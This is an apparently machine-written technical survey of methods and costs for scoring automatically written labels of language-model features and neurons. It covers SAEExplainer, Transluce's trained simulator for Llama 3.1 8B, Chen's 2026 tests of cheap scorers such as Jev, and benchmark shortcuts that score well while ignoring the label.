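TokenChange needs a separate pass for each feature, because a pass altered for one feature cannot be reused for another. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, running 32 texts of 32 tokens per feature takes about 134 million tokens. That is 42 times the 3.2 million needed for all features together when the labels come from activating contexts. VocabProj takes little compute even at scale, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per feature and no text.

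### The output score in SAEExplainer

He, Zhao and colleagues also used the multiple-choice test in *SAEExplainer* (June 2026). They trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's direction, and rewarded labels from which another model could write text that activated the feature. They evaluated the results with the same three prompts and two random features, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the judge. The paper does not give the length of the steered texts, but if they were as long as those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the work per feature was about the same.

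The main comparison covered 1,800 features, 300 from each of two layers in three subject models, so 600 were from Gemma 2 9B. In that model, labels from SAEExplainer passed 71.0% of the time in layer 20 and 72.3% in layer 31. Labels from four other sources, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed between 57.3% and 64.0% of the time.

Differences of this size are hard to establish with 300 features, because each feature contributes only a right or wrong answer. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer beat GPT-5's labels by 6.0 points on the output score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12. On generative accuracy, which tests whether ten sentences written from the label activate the feature, it led by 5.9 points, with a narrower interval of 2.2 to 9.7. Halving the width of the output score's interval would take about 1,200 features. At the speed assumed above, steering Gemma 2 9B with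 the 900 additional features and new random ones would take about half an hour, so computing time is a poor reason to keep the sample small.

The output score also fell in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B and was lowest at 90% of the model's depth, although the labels still predicted activating inputs well there. Paulo and colleagues found a rise instead. The difference probably comes from how the labels were made. Paulo's group wrote theirs from the feature's effect on the output, while He and colleagues trained their explainer to find text that activates the feature. When He's group tested the training procedure by choosing the best-activating label from ten candidates instead of two, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell, which supports this explanation.

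## Transluce's trained simulator for Llama 3.1 8B neurons

The scorers described so far are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. A small model trained only to simulate activations needs no instructions or worked examples, so each score costs much less. Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, trained such a model and used it on every MLP neuron (a unit in the layers that process each token separately) of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cost of about $0.046 per neuron, which includes writing many candidate labels, scoring them and choosing among them.

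### Choosing the best of 25 labels

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in total. Unlike SAE features, these neurons can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, often on different text. One neuron was strongly negative in texts about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive in a text that mentioned the east coast. Transluce therefore labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which made 917,504 labels.

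Software ran the model on a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Each context was up to 95 tokens long, including a standard 30-token opening for a chat. Each label then took three steps:

1. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o mini read 10 to 20 of the strongest contexts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a candidate label. It did this 25 times with different selections of contexts.
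2. The simulator predicted the activations for each candidate on 25 held-out contexts, of which 20 were strongly activating and five were random.
3. Software kept the candidate with the highest correlation between predicted and true activations.

Candidate labels for the same neuron can get very different scores. For a neuron that was active on word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", five candidates scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The lowest-scoring label described technical information and official documentation.

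To get better candidate labels, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50 for each direction of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned model reached a score that would have taken the original about 150. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the highest-scoring labels for 8,000 neurons, and its labels scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's. But its speed depended on how many GPUs they had, so they used GPT-4o mini for the full set.

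Labels scored higher when the explainer's prompt had one worked example instead of several, and when the explainer gave the label without writing out its reasoning first. These choices also shortened the prompts and replies. Choi and colleagues suspect that the extra examples and the written reasoning made the candidate labels less varied.

### One pass without placeholders

OpenAI's all-at-once method also takes one call per text, but Choi and colleagues found it too slow for 25 candidates per label. Only a large model can do the task from instructions alone, and the placeholders make the prompt long.

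Choi and colleagues built their simulator by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each position in the text, it predicts the neuron's activation on the current token, as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token. The input is just the label and the text. One training example paired the label "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the text "Submissions are due September 1st". The text has eight tokens, so a single pass gives eight predictions, without generating any text.

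The simulator and the subject model split text into the same tokens, so each prediction lines up with a true activation. Some neurons are active on the special markers that divide a chat into turns, but because of the shared tokenization, the simulator could not score labels that mentioned these markers. Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to stand in for them.

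Choi and colleagues trained the simulator in two rounds because people would have had to write accurate training labels by hand. For the first simulator, they took 2,109 neurons and paired each context with a randomly chosen candidate label, good or bad. This gave 105,450 examples, and they trained on about 96,000 of them. They used the first simulator to pick the best candidate labels for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, then trained the second simulator on about 20,000 examples with those labels. They used the second simulator to score the full set.

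### Accuracy compared with a prompted 70B model

Choi and colleagues compared the automated labels with a human expert's labels for 100 neurons, using one direction of each neuron. They scored both sets with the trained simulator and with Llama 3.1 70B given OpenAI's prompt.

| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

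The trained simulator predicted the activations far better than a model almost nine times its size. The automated labels had the higher average score with both simulators, and both differences were statistically significant.

A trained simulator could give higher scores to labels written in the style of its training labels, which came from a similar explainer. The table shows little sign of this, because training raised the scores of human and automated labels by the same proportion, about 60%. However, the expert could revise each label to raise its score on the trained simulator, so the human labels may also be fitted to it. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people, and then give higher scores to labels that are less useful to a reader.

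Choi and colleagues did not test a commercial simulator, because most commercial models don't return the necessary log probabilities. In the closest available comparison, by Paulo and colleagues, the median simulation score was only 0.04 higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama 70B. That gain is much smaller than the 0.23 that Choi and colleagues obtained by training. The trained simulator would therefore probably beat Claude on Llama's neurons, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because the two studies used different features and contexts.

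### What the $0.046 pays for

The appendix to the 2024 post gives the number of tokens, the GPU-hours and a dollar total for each. The token cost matches, to the cent, prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Those are twice GPT-4o mini's standard prices at the time, presumably because OpenAI charges more to run a fine-tuned copy. The GPU cost works out to $1.79 per hour for each A100.

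| Item | Quantity | Cost | Cents per neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate labels, input | 50.8 billion tokens | $15,237 | 3.32 | 72% |
| Candidate labels, output | 595 million tokens | $714 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Scoring, rented GPUs | 2,891 GPU-hours | $5,174 | 1.13 | 24% |
| Total | | $21,125 | 4.60 | |

Writing the candidates cost three times as much as scoring them, and the only hardware included in the cost is the GPUs that ran the simulator. The explainer wrote 25 candidates for each of 917,504 labels, or about 22.9 million in total, and read 2,214 input tokens for each candidate. The prompts were long because each contained 10 to 20 contexts. The selection of contexts changed every time, so the explainer had to read new text for every candidate.

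The total can be updated for other prices. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the explainer's prices per million tokens and $h$ is the price of a GPU-hour, the cost in dollars is

$$C = 50{,}791\,p_{\text{in}} + 595\,p_{\text{out}} + 2{,}891\,h$$

Replacing GPT-4o mini with the fine-tuned Llama 8B explainer would remove the first two terms and add GPU time. The simulator processed about 54 billion tokens of contexts in its 2,891 hours. At the same speed, reading the explainer's prompts would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and cost $4,800. The total cost would fall to roughly $10,000, plus the time needed to write the labels.

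The $0.046 leaves out the cost of training the simulator and the explainer, and of running the subject model on the text. The text comes to about 154 million contexts. The simulator handled 55 contexts per second on each GPU, and the subject model is the same size, so running it would take about 780 GPU-hours, or $1,400.

### Price per score

Each neuron cost $0.046 and got two labels, so the cost to compare with that of an SAE feature is 2.3 cents per label. Detection on 100 contexts with Llama 70B costs 0.59 cents per feature at the prices in the 2025 paper, and writing one label adds at most a few hundredths of a cent. Transluce's labels therefore cost almost four times as much, but each was the best of 25 candidates.

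For scoring alone, though, simulation is cheaper than detection. One simulation score costs 0.023 cents, or $23 per 100,000 labels, compared with $588 for detection. All 25 simulation scores for one label together cost 0.56 cents, about the same as a single detection score. Simulation also costs less than half as much as embedding scoring.

The simulator is cheaper mostly because it reads about 3,000 tokens per label, compared with 17,000 for detection, and has about a ninth as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because Transluce's price is for rented GPUs that were busy throughout, whereas the detection price includes a provider's margin and idle time. The two methods also cover different amounts of text, with 25 contexts of 95 tokens for the simulator and 100 contexts of 32 tokens for detection.

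If the token counts of Paulo and colleagues are scaled to Transluce's contexts, prompted all-at-once simulation would use about 33,000 input tokens per label, which would cost about 1.1 cents with Llama 70B. Scoring all 22.9 million candidates this way would have cost about $260,000, compared with $5,174 for the trained simulator. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out every activation, each label would cost about 96 cents, more than 4,000 times as much as with the trained simulator.

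To compare two ways of formatting the explainer's prompt, Choi and colleagues used 2,000 neurons with the trained simulator but only 100 with the prompted 70B model, citing the 70B model's higher cost.

### When training pays off

Training is a fixed cost, so it pays off once the savings on individual scores exceed it. If $F$ is the cost of training, $c_{\text{alt}}$ the price of one score from another method and $c_{\text{sim}}$ the price of one score from the trained simulator, the break-even number of scored labels is

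$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{alt}} - c_{\text{sim}}}$$

Choi and colleagues don't give $F$, but the size of their training set allows a rough estimate. The two rounds needed about 205,000 candidate labels in total, which would cost $143 at the full run's price per candidate. Scoring the second round's candidates adds $23. Training covered about 117,000 short texts, which would take six GPU-hours, or $11, even at a tenth of the simulator's normal speed. The total is just under $180.

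This estimate ignores salaries and failed attempts, which probably cost far more. The table therefore shows the break-even point for training costs of $200 and $10,000. The $10,000 figure is an example, not an estimate of what Transluce spent.

| Alternative method | Price per 100,000 labels | Break-even at $200 | Break-even at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Llama 70B, with caching | $223 | 100,000 labels | 5 million labels |
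| Detection, Llama 70B | $588 | 35,000 labels | 1.8 million labels |
| All-at-once simulation, Llama 70B | $1,130 | 18,000 labels | 900,000 labels |
| Written-out simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $96,000 | 210 labels | 10,400 labels |

Whether training a simulator saves money depends on the number of labels scored, not the number of features. A dictionary of 16,000 features with one label each is too small to justify training one in place of detection or all-at-once simulation with Llama. With 25 candidate labels per feature, the same dictionary needs 400,000 scores, enough to recover a training cost of $200 against every method in the table, but not $10,000 against the Llama methods. Transluce's 22.9 million scores would have justified spending up to about $46,000 on training, even compared with cached detection.

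A researcher who only wants to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can use Transluce's *llama_8b_simulator* instead of training a simulator. Its weights are free to download under the permissive MIT licence, and at about 16 GB they fit on one graphics card. A much smaller trained scorer, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters, was tested in 2026.

### Limits of the 2024 tests

Choi and colleagues expect their method to work for SAE features too, but they tested it only on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was therefore unknown in 2024 how well the simulator could score labels for features that are active on far fewer tokens.

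Most of the scoring contexts were the ones in the held-out text that activated the neuron most strongly. A label can score well on them and still fail to describe the neuron's weaker activations, which sometimes matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The five random contexts also do little to catch labels that are too broad. When people used the labels in Transluce's interface for inspecting and steering the model, Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that measures precision.

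The published scores are also slightly too high, because each label was selected and scored on the same contexts. On fresh contexts for 100 neurons, scores differed by only 0.04 on average and were often lower. Choi and colleagues say they did not rescore every label on fresh contexts because of the cost, and estimate that doing so would take 116 GPU-hours. At their hourly rate, that is about $208, or 1% of the bill, and it would have removed the bias from every score in the database.

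### Reuse and retraining up to 2026

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the method to SAE features by training a new simulator for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, so they didn't have to pay for writing candidates for the training data. That cost made up most of the estimate above. Transluce has also published this simulator, in a version dated December 2025. According to its model card, it runs only with Transluce's own code.

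On 1,550 held-out features, the Neuronpedia labels had an average simulator score of 0.433. Labels from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Li and colleagues had trained to describe its own features scored 0.451. The new labels may be better, but existing labels are an imperfect basis for training a simulator. Li and colleagues examined 100 of their own labels that a language model had judged completely different from Neuronpedia's, and attributed 43.5% of the disagreements to vague or wrong Neuronpedia labels. The share of all Neuronpedia labels that are vague or wrong is probably much lower, because they examined only cases where the labels disagreed.

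They also used the simulator to score descriptions of complete activations and of differences between two activations, neither of which is an SAE feature. The best average scores were 0.506 for complete activations and 0.340 for differences. When they repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 9B, they reported no simulator scores, only a language model's judgments of how similar the new labels were to the existing ones.

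*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 simulator without retraining it. The system traces which groups of neurons contribute to a particular answer and labels each group. For every input token, it calculates how much that token contributed to the group's activation. The simulator can predict these contributions from a label because they have the same form as activations, with one number per token.

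They tested this on eight groups of neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B Instruct name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The best of 20 automated labels scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for labels by a human expert. Eight groups are too few to detect a small difference, but the high scores suggest the simulator can handle numbers it wasn't trained on.

The simulator couldn't score labels for a group's effect on the output, because these labels concern possible next tokens that don't appear in the text. For these labels, Arora and colleagues paid to use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had it write out its predictions. They also limit the 2024 explainer and simulator to subject models with the Llama 3 tokenizer, so a model that splits text differently needs a newly trained simulator.

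## A 2026 test of very cheap scorers

Transluce's simulator is cheap to run, but it only works for subject models that split text into tokens as Llama 3 does, and someone had to train it first. Chen's October 2026 preprint tests four other kinds of cheap scorer:

- *Jev* is a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Its size is not public.
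- *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* simulates activations with OpenAI's all-at-once method.
- *Laya* is an open model of the same type as Jev. Chen tried versions with 322 million and 421 million parameters.
- A small *trained encoder* with 22.7 million parameters predicts which tokens activate the feature.

### How a decision model scores a label

Jev and Laya are typed decision models. Such a model receives some text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for every option instead of writing a reply. As *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes it, the model gives each option $i$ a number $z_i$ and converts the numbers into probabilities:

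$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers therefore get graded answers without log probabilities, which few commercial language models still offer. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through OpenRouter, and none of the interfaces returned usable token probabilities.

The answer always has the right format, but it can still be wrong. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* found that these models can follow an option's name, such as "yes", instead of the definition that comes with it.

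Jev's interface has three types of question, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*: choosing among options, rating something on a scale, and judging whether a statement is true. Chen used the true-or-false type for detection and fuzzing, and ratings for simulation. To simulate a feature on one text, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It sends Jev the label and the text, with a number attached to every token.
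2. For every token, it adds a question that repeats the token and its number and lists the levels of the rating scale. On the ten-level scale, 0 means "nothing to do with the description" and 9 means "the strongest possible instance of the description".
3. It takes the probabilities that Jev returns for the levels and calculates the expected level, just as OpenAI's code does with the numbers from 0 to 10.

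One request held up to 70 questions, enough for a 64-token text. With ten levels, 64 questions take about 10,600 tokens. This is well below the 64,000 tokens that Jev accepts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*.

Unlike the subject model, Jev can use words that come after the token in question, but this made little difference. On 100 neurons, Jev's average score was 0.185 with the whole text and 0.182 with the text cut off at the token.

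### The arithmetic behind Jev's prices

TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens and no charge for output. The cost of simulation is therefore

$$C = F \times n \times q \times \frac{\$0.042}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $F$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of tokens scored per feature, and $q$ the number of input tokens that Jev reads for each scored token. Chen measured $q$ at 69.3 with a two-level scale and 165.3 with a ten-level scale. These numbers are high because the request repeats the scale for every token.

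With 100 contexts of 32 tokens, $n$ is 3,200. The two-level scale then takes 3,200 × 69.3 = 221,760 input tokens per feature, or 22.2 billion for 100,000 features, which cost $931. The table compares this with the estimates for Llama 70B by Paulo and colleagues, which also cover 100,000 features with 100 contexts each. The token count for detection with Jev is calculated from its cost.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Price per million | Cost |
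|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Jev, two levels | 221,760 | $0.042 | $931 |
| Simulation, Jev, ten levels | 528,960 | $0.042 | $2,222 |
| Simulation, Llama 70B, all at once | 104,900 | $0.34 | $3,600 |
| Detection, Jev | 13,800 | $0.042 | $58 |
| Detection, Llama 70B | 17,000 | $0.34 | $588 |

Simulation with Jev uses about twice as many tokens as all-at-once simulation, even with the two-level scale, and is cheaper only because each token costs about an eighth as much. At Jev's token price, all-at-once simulation with Llama would cost $441.

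The saving therefore depends on TypeSafe keeping its price low. Two-level simulation would lose its advantage if the price rose to about $0.16 per million tokens, and ten-level simulation would lose it at about $0.07. Almeida expects the price to fall but admits that the company can't prove it isn't subsidised.

Detection with Jev uses slightly fewer tokens than detection with Llama, and the tokens are cheaper, so it costs a tenth as much. At $58, it costs nearly the same as embedding scoring, which Paulo and colleagues priced at about $50.

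Ten-level simulation with Jev costs $4,443 for 200 contexts per feature, while Llama costs $3,600 for only 100. For the same number of contexts, Llama costs 1.6 times as much as Jev.

Chen also projects the cost of scoring whole dictionaries on 640 tokens per feature, a sample size taken from OpenAI's 2023 study. The largest example has 425,984 features, which is 16,384 for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Two-level simulation takes 640 × 69.3 = 44,352 input tokens per feature, or 18.9 billion in total, and costs $794. Detection on the same amount of text takes about 1,770 input tokens per feature and costs $32. Both costs are low partly because 640 tokens is a fifth of the text in the table above.

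Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Jev's median response time was 1.15 seconds. With eight requests running at once, scoring the 425,984 features would take 156 hours by simulation and 17 hours by detection. Sending more requests in parallel could cut simulation to about 54 hours at best, because TypeSafe allows only 1,200 requests per minute.

A trained simulator is still far cheaper where one exists. Transluce's simulator costs $23 per 100,000 labels, with 25 contexts of 95 tokens per label, and Jev with two levels would cost about $690 for the same text. The simulator reads each text once, whereas Jev reads a separate question for every token.

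### Two levels or ten

The ten-level scale costs 2.4 times as much as the two-level scale. Whether it gives better scores seems to depend on what the researcher is scoring.

On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the average correlation was 0.197 with a ten-level scale, 0.191 with four levels and about 0.179 with two. The two-level scale did worse than the ten-level scale on 258 of the neurons, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

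On 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, the order was reversed, with averages of 0.502 for two levels, 0.497 for four and 0.476 for ten. These differences are too small to show that fewer levels are better. The test was also weak because Chen ran it on texts made by joining four short snippets. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity at the centre of each snippet did as well as Jev, scoring 0.496.

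One likely reason for the contrast is that simulation scores for SAE features depend mainly on picking out the active tokens, whereas neurons are active to some degree on many more tokens. A scale of 0 and 1 also still allows graded predictions, because the expected level is the probability of a 1, which can take any value in between.

Chen tried two ways of shortening the questions. Giving the token's number without the token itself cut the two-level question from 69.3 to 47.2 tokens, but the score fell from 0.502 to 0.341. Describing the ten levels once per request and listing just numerals in each question cut the ten-level question from 165.3 to 110.4 tokens, and the score fell from 0.476 to 0.463. A researcher who wants ten levels could therefore cut the question's length by a third for a small loss in score, although the four-level scale used even fewer tokens and scored higher on these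 features.

The cheapest prices, $931 and $794, are for a two-level scale, whereas Jev's main accuracy results, including the best figures and those below, are for a ten-level scale.

### Accuracy compared with GPT-4

Because OpenAI published GPT-4's simulations in 2023, Chen could compare new scorers with GPT-4 on 400 neurons without paying to run GPT-4. At ten levels and 640 tokens per neuron, one pass over the 400 neurons with Jev costs about $1.78. Scoring all 307,200 neurons would cost about $1,365.

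The second test used text that Chen had cut and processed as described below. In the last column, each feature has another feature's label, so a scorer that relies on the label should score close to 0.

| Scorer | 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 49 SAE features, natural text | Natural text, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.160 | – | – |
| Jev, ten levels | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all at once | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.019 |
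| Laya, 322M | 0.012 | – | – |
| Laya, 421M | 0.000 | – | – |
| Trained encoder, 22.7M | – | 0.193 | – |

Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, but its lead disappears when the score compares only the order of the activations. On that measure, Spearman correlation, Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083.

Most of Jev's lead also comes from telling texts apart and not from finding the right tokens within them. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

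$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \eta\hat{\eta}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average activation, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' true and predicted averages. $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in the true activations lies between texts, and $\hat{\eta}$ is the same measure for the predictions. Of Jev's lead of 0.037, about 0.010 came from the within-text part and 0.027 from the between-text part. A scorer that recognises which texts activate a neuron does well on the between-text part even if it can't identify the word responsible.

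Another possible reason for the lead is that Jev's training data included the answers. OpenAI's data have been public since 2023, and TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on.

Llama 8B averaged 0.035 lower than GPT-4 but scored higher on 182 of the 400 neurons. Chen could not establish a difference between the two in Pearson correlation. Neither Laya model did measurably better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones, and changing how the prompt presented the text did not help. Chen does not generalize from these two models to open decision models as a whole.

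Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev on a different kind of work, sorting texts into categories for social science. It did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale (macro-F1), but at a median cost 44 times lower. On a task about empathy, its confidence was high although it performed close to chance.

In the 2026 test, the cheaper model, Jev, kept the texts it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. This matched or beat the language model alone at a quarter to half of the cost. Researchers could try the same with detection. If Jev passed 40% of contexts to Llama 70B, detection for 100,000 features would cost about $58 + $235 = $293, half the price of using Llama throughout. Nobody has yet tested this on feature labels, and it only works if Jev's confidence is reliable on them.

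### Natural text and detection

For the second test, Chen cut 64-token windows from OpenWebText. Each feature had five windows in which it was active and five random windows. In the active windows, the strongest activation was at a random position. Chen computed the activations for this study, so they were not in Jev's training data.

Jev and Llama 8B both scored far higher with the correct labels than with shuffled ones, which shows that they were using the labels. Most of Jev's 0.331 came from ranking tokens within a window. A stricter baseline, which always predicts activity at one position chosen for each feature using the true activations, scored 0.171. Jev beat this baseline on 38 of the 49 features, and Llama beat it on only 25.

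When Chen recomputed the activations without the marker that normally opens a text, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's stored values was only 0.082. With the marker, the correlation was 0.978. A researcher who left out the marker would pay to score every label against the wrong activations.

Chen tested detection and fuzzing on 50 features with contexts stored on Neuronpedia. In detection, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so the $58 detection score depends on the label, at least on these short contexts. In fuzzing, Jev scored 0.797, Llama 70B 0.790, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.841 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.858.

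Jev's fuzzing score could probably be higher. Its AUROC of 0.949 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.88 if the scores for the two groups of contexts follow bell curves with the same spread. Chen fixed the threshold for a yes at 0.5 in advance, and a better threshold would recover some of the difference between the measured accuracy and 0.88. For detection, the AUROC of 0.893 corresponds to 0.81, which is close to the measured accuracy, so the 0.5 threshold was about right.

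### Running Llama 8B on one graphics card

Llama 8B ran on a single NVIDIA H200 with OpenAI's prompt and its "unknown" placeholders. It processed 11,590 texts, including those with shuffled labels, in 2 hours and 10 minutes, or about 1.5 texts per second.

The graphics card was busy only 4.6% of the time because it was waiting for the CPU to process long lists of likely tokens. All-at-once simulation needs the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at every placeholder, and the software that ran the model got them by listing the 100 most likely tokens at every position of the prompt. Reading the values for the eleven numbers directly from the model would avoid the delay.

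Chen had planned to request only the 20 most likely tokens. In a trial with 100 texts, 21 failed because at least one placeholder had no number among its top 20. Even with 100 tokens, 88 of the 11,590 texts failed, and Chen left them out instead of entering zeros. The limits of commercial interfaces therefore look more restrictive than the earlier count of twelve candidates suggests, because twelve are enough only if the numbers are the most likely tokens, and a small model often gives other tokens a higher probability.

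At the measured speed, scoring 100,000 features on ten texts each would take about 187 hours. That would cost $374 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a graphics card. Jev would cost $186 with two levels and $444 with ten. Better software that used the card fully could in principle cut the time by a factor of about 20 and the cost to less than $20. A free model on a rented card could then cost less than Jev, although its scores in Chen's tests were also lower.

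### A trained encoder that learned the wrong lesson

Chen trained the encoder on contexts stored on Neuronpedia for 360 features. It takes a label and a context and predicts whether each token activates the feature. It should cost very little to run, since it has about one-eighteenth as many parameters as the encoder that Paulo and colleagues used for embedding scoring. However, it has to process every context again for each label, whereas embedding scoring can reuse its vectors for random contexts.

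On 100 features that it had not seen in training, the encoder scored 0.526, but a copy trained without labels scored 0.438, 83% as much. On natural text, the score of the encoder trained with labels fell 63%, to 0.193. Jev's score fell only 31%, from 0.478 on the stored contexts to 0.331 on natural text.

The most likely cause is that Neuronpedia's software cut most of the stored contexts so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. The encoder could do well by predicting activity in the middle of every context, which did not work on natural text. Anyone training a cheap scorer should cut the training contexts at random positions and also train a copy without labels, to see how much the labels contribute.

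### Rules that score well without the label

The same flaw affects published scores. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Most runs had 20 activating contexts of 17 tokens and five non-activating ones. In 91.3% of the activating contexts, the strongest activation was on the middle (ninth) token.

Chen then wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers yes only if the ninth token, the middle one, is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. The rule works because the marks in activating contexts nearly always include the middle token, while those in non-activating contexts almost never do.

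A second rule uses only the number of marks. The software put an average of 3.6 marks on each non-activating context and 1.9 on each activating one. Checking whether a context had the number typical of non-activating contexts gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

The 0.979 score depends on which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia does not store this, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on non-activating contexts were at random positions instead, the first rule would score 0.880 and would no longer reliably beat the language models. The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions in these contexts, so its result is more certain.

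There is a limit to what any rule of this kind can score. If $P_+$ is the distribution of marks on activating contexts and $P_-$ the distribution on non-activating ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A score of 0.969 requires a distance of at least 0.938, so the two distributions of marks hardly overlap. If they were identical, every such rule would score 0.5. Chen suggests making them identical by copying the marks from activating contexts onto the non-activating ones, but has not built or tested such a set.

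Current versions of EleutherAI's delphi library have a related problem. They no longer centre the contexts by default, but they always mark the same position in non-activating contexts. A rule that answers no whenever that position has a mark scored 0.978 on contexts that Chen built with delphi's code. Chen also found that the explainer had used 10 of the 50 test contexts for each feature to write the label, which could separately raise scores.

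Simulation scores also have a weakness, because a simulator can score relatively well just by separating strongly activating texts from random ones. OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating texts for each neuron first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's or Jev's. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it simulated the texts without knowing their order.

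Detection contexts have no marks, so the two fuzzing rules don't apply to them.

These checks add almost nothing to the cost of scoring. Rules that don't use the label need no model. Scoring all the features again with shuffled labels would double the cost, but a sample of a few hundred is enough to show whether the scorer relies on the label. With Jev at 100 contexts per feature, a shuffled detection test on 500 features costs about 29 cents.

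### Whether the rankings are wrong

The middle-token rule beat the scorers, but that does not prove they used it. Chen looked for stored fuzzing contexts in which the rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 per scorer. The language models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating contexts that had no mark in the middle, and rejected all five non-activating contexts that had one. They seem to have judged the text, though 16 contexts are too few to be sure. Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest this, because random labels scored only 0.51 in fuzzing, and a scorer that relied on the marks would have done much better.

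It is harder to rule out that the language models used the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on the features where the counting rule was more accurate, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3. Alternatively, the same features may be easy for both.

Chen also tested whether the flawed contexts change how features rank, by comparing Jev's simulation scores for the same 49 features on stored contexts and on natural text. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, while the stored scores had a correlation of 0.512 with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. Chen could not show that the flaw had put the features in the wrong order. Jev's scores were higher on the stored contexts for 44 of the 49 features, but the flaw may not be the only cause, because the stored contexts were also shorter and included fewer random texts.

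This test could have missed a smaller effect. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it did not detect the flaw until the flaw made up about 60% of the mixture. Published rankings of features may therefore be sound, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret without a baseline that ignores the label.

The evidence for very cheap scoring comes from one preprint, which used subject models from the GPT-2 family. Its best scorer, TypeSafe's Jev, is a commercial model whose design and training data are secret. Chen reports no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe, and presents Jev as proof that a scorer can pass these tests, not as a recommendation. If TypeSafe changes or withdraws version 1.13, other researchers will not be able to repeat the measurements with it. Llama 8B scored lower, but its weights will stay available.

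## How much a score changes when the scoring is repeated

A score summarises a limited number of answers, so scoring the same label again on other contexts gives a different number. Chen had Jev score 105 labels for 49 features and compared the results from two halves of the same contexts. The halves gave different best labels for 25% or 31% of the features, depending on the set of contexts. Chen concluded that ten texts per feature were too few to rank the labels. Jev's randomness caused little of this difference, because its predictions for identical inputs correlated at 0.995 or more between runs.

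### The error in one feature's score

The size of this effect follows from the number of contexts. Suppose the scorer answers correctly with probability $p_+$ on activating contexts and $p_-$ on non-activating ones. Over $n$ independent answers, the measured accuracy has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Balanced accuracy averages the two, so its standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is

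$$\text{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_+(1-p_+)}{n_+} + \frac{p_-(1-p_-)}{n_-}}$$

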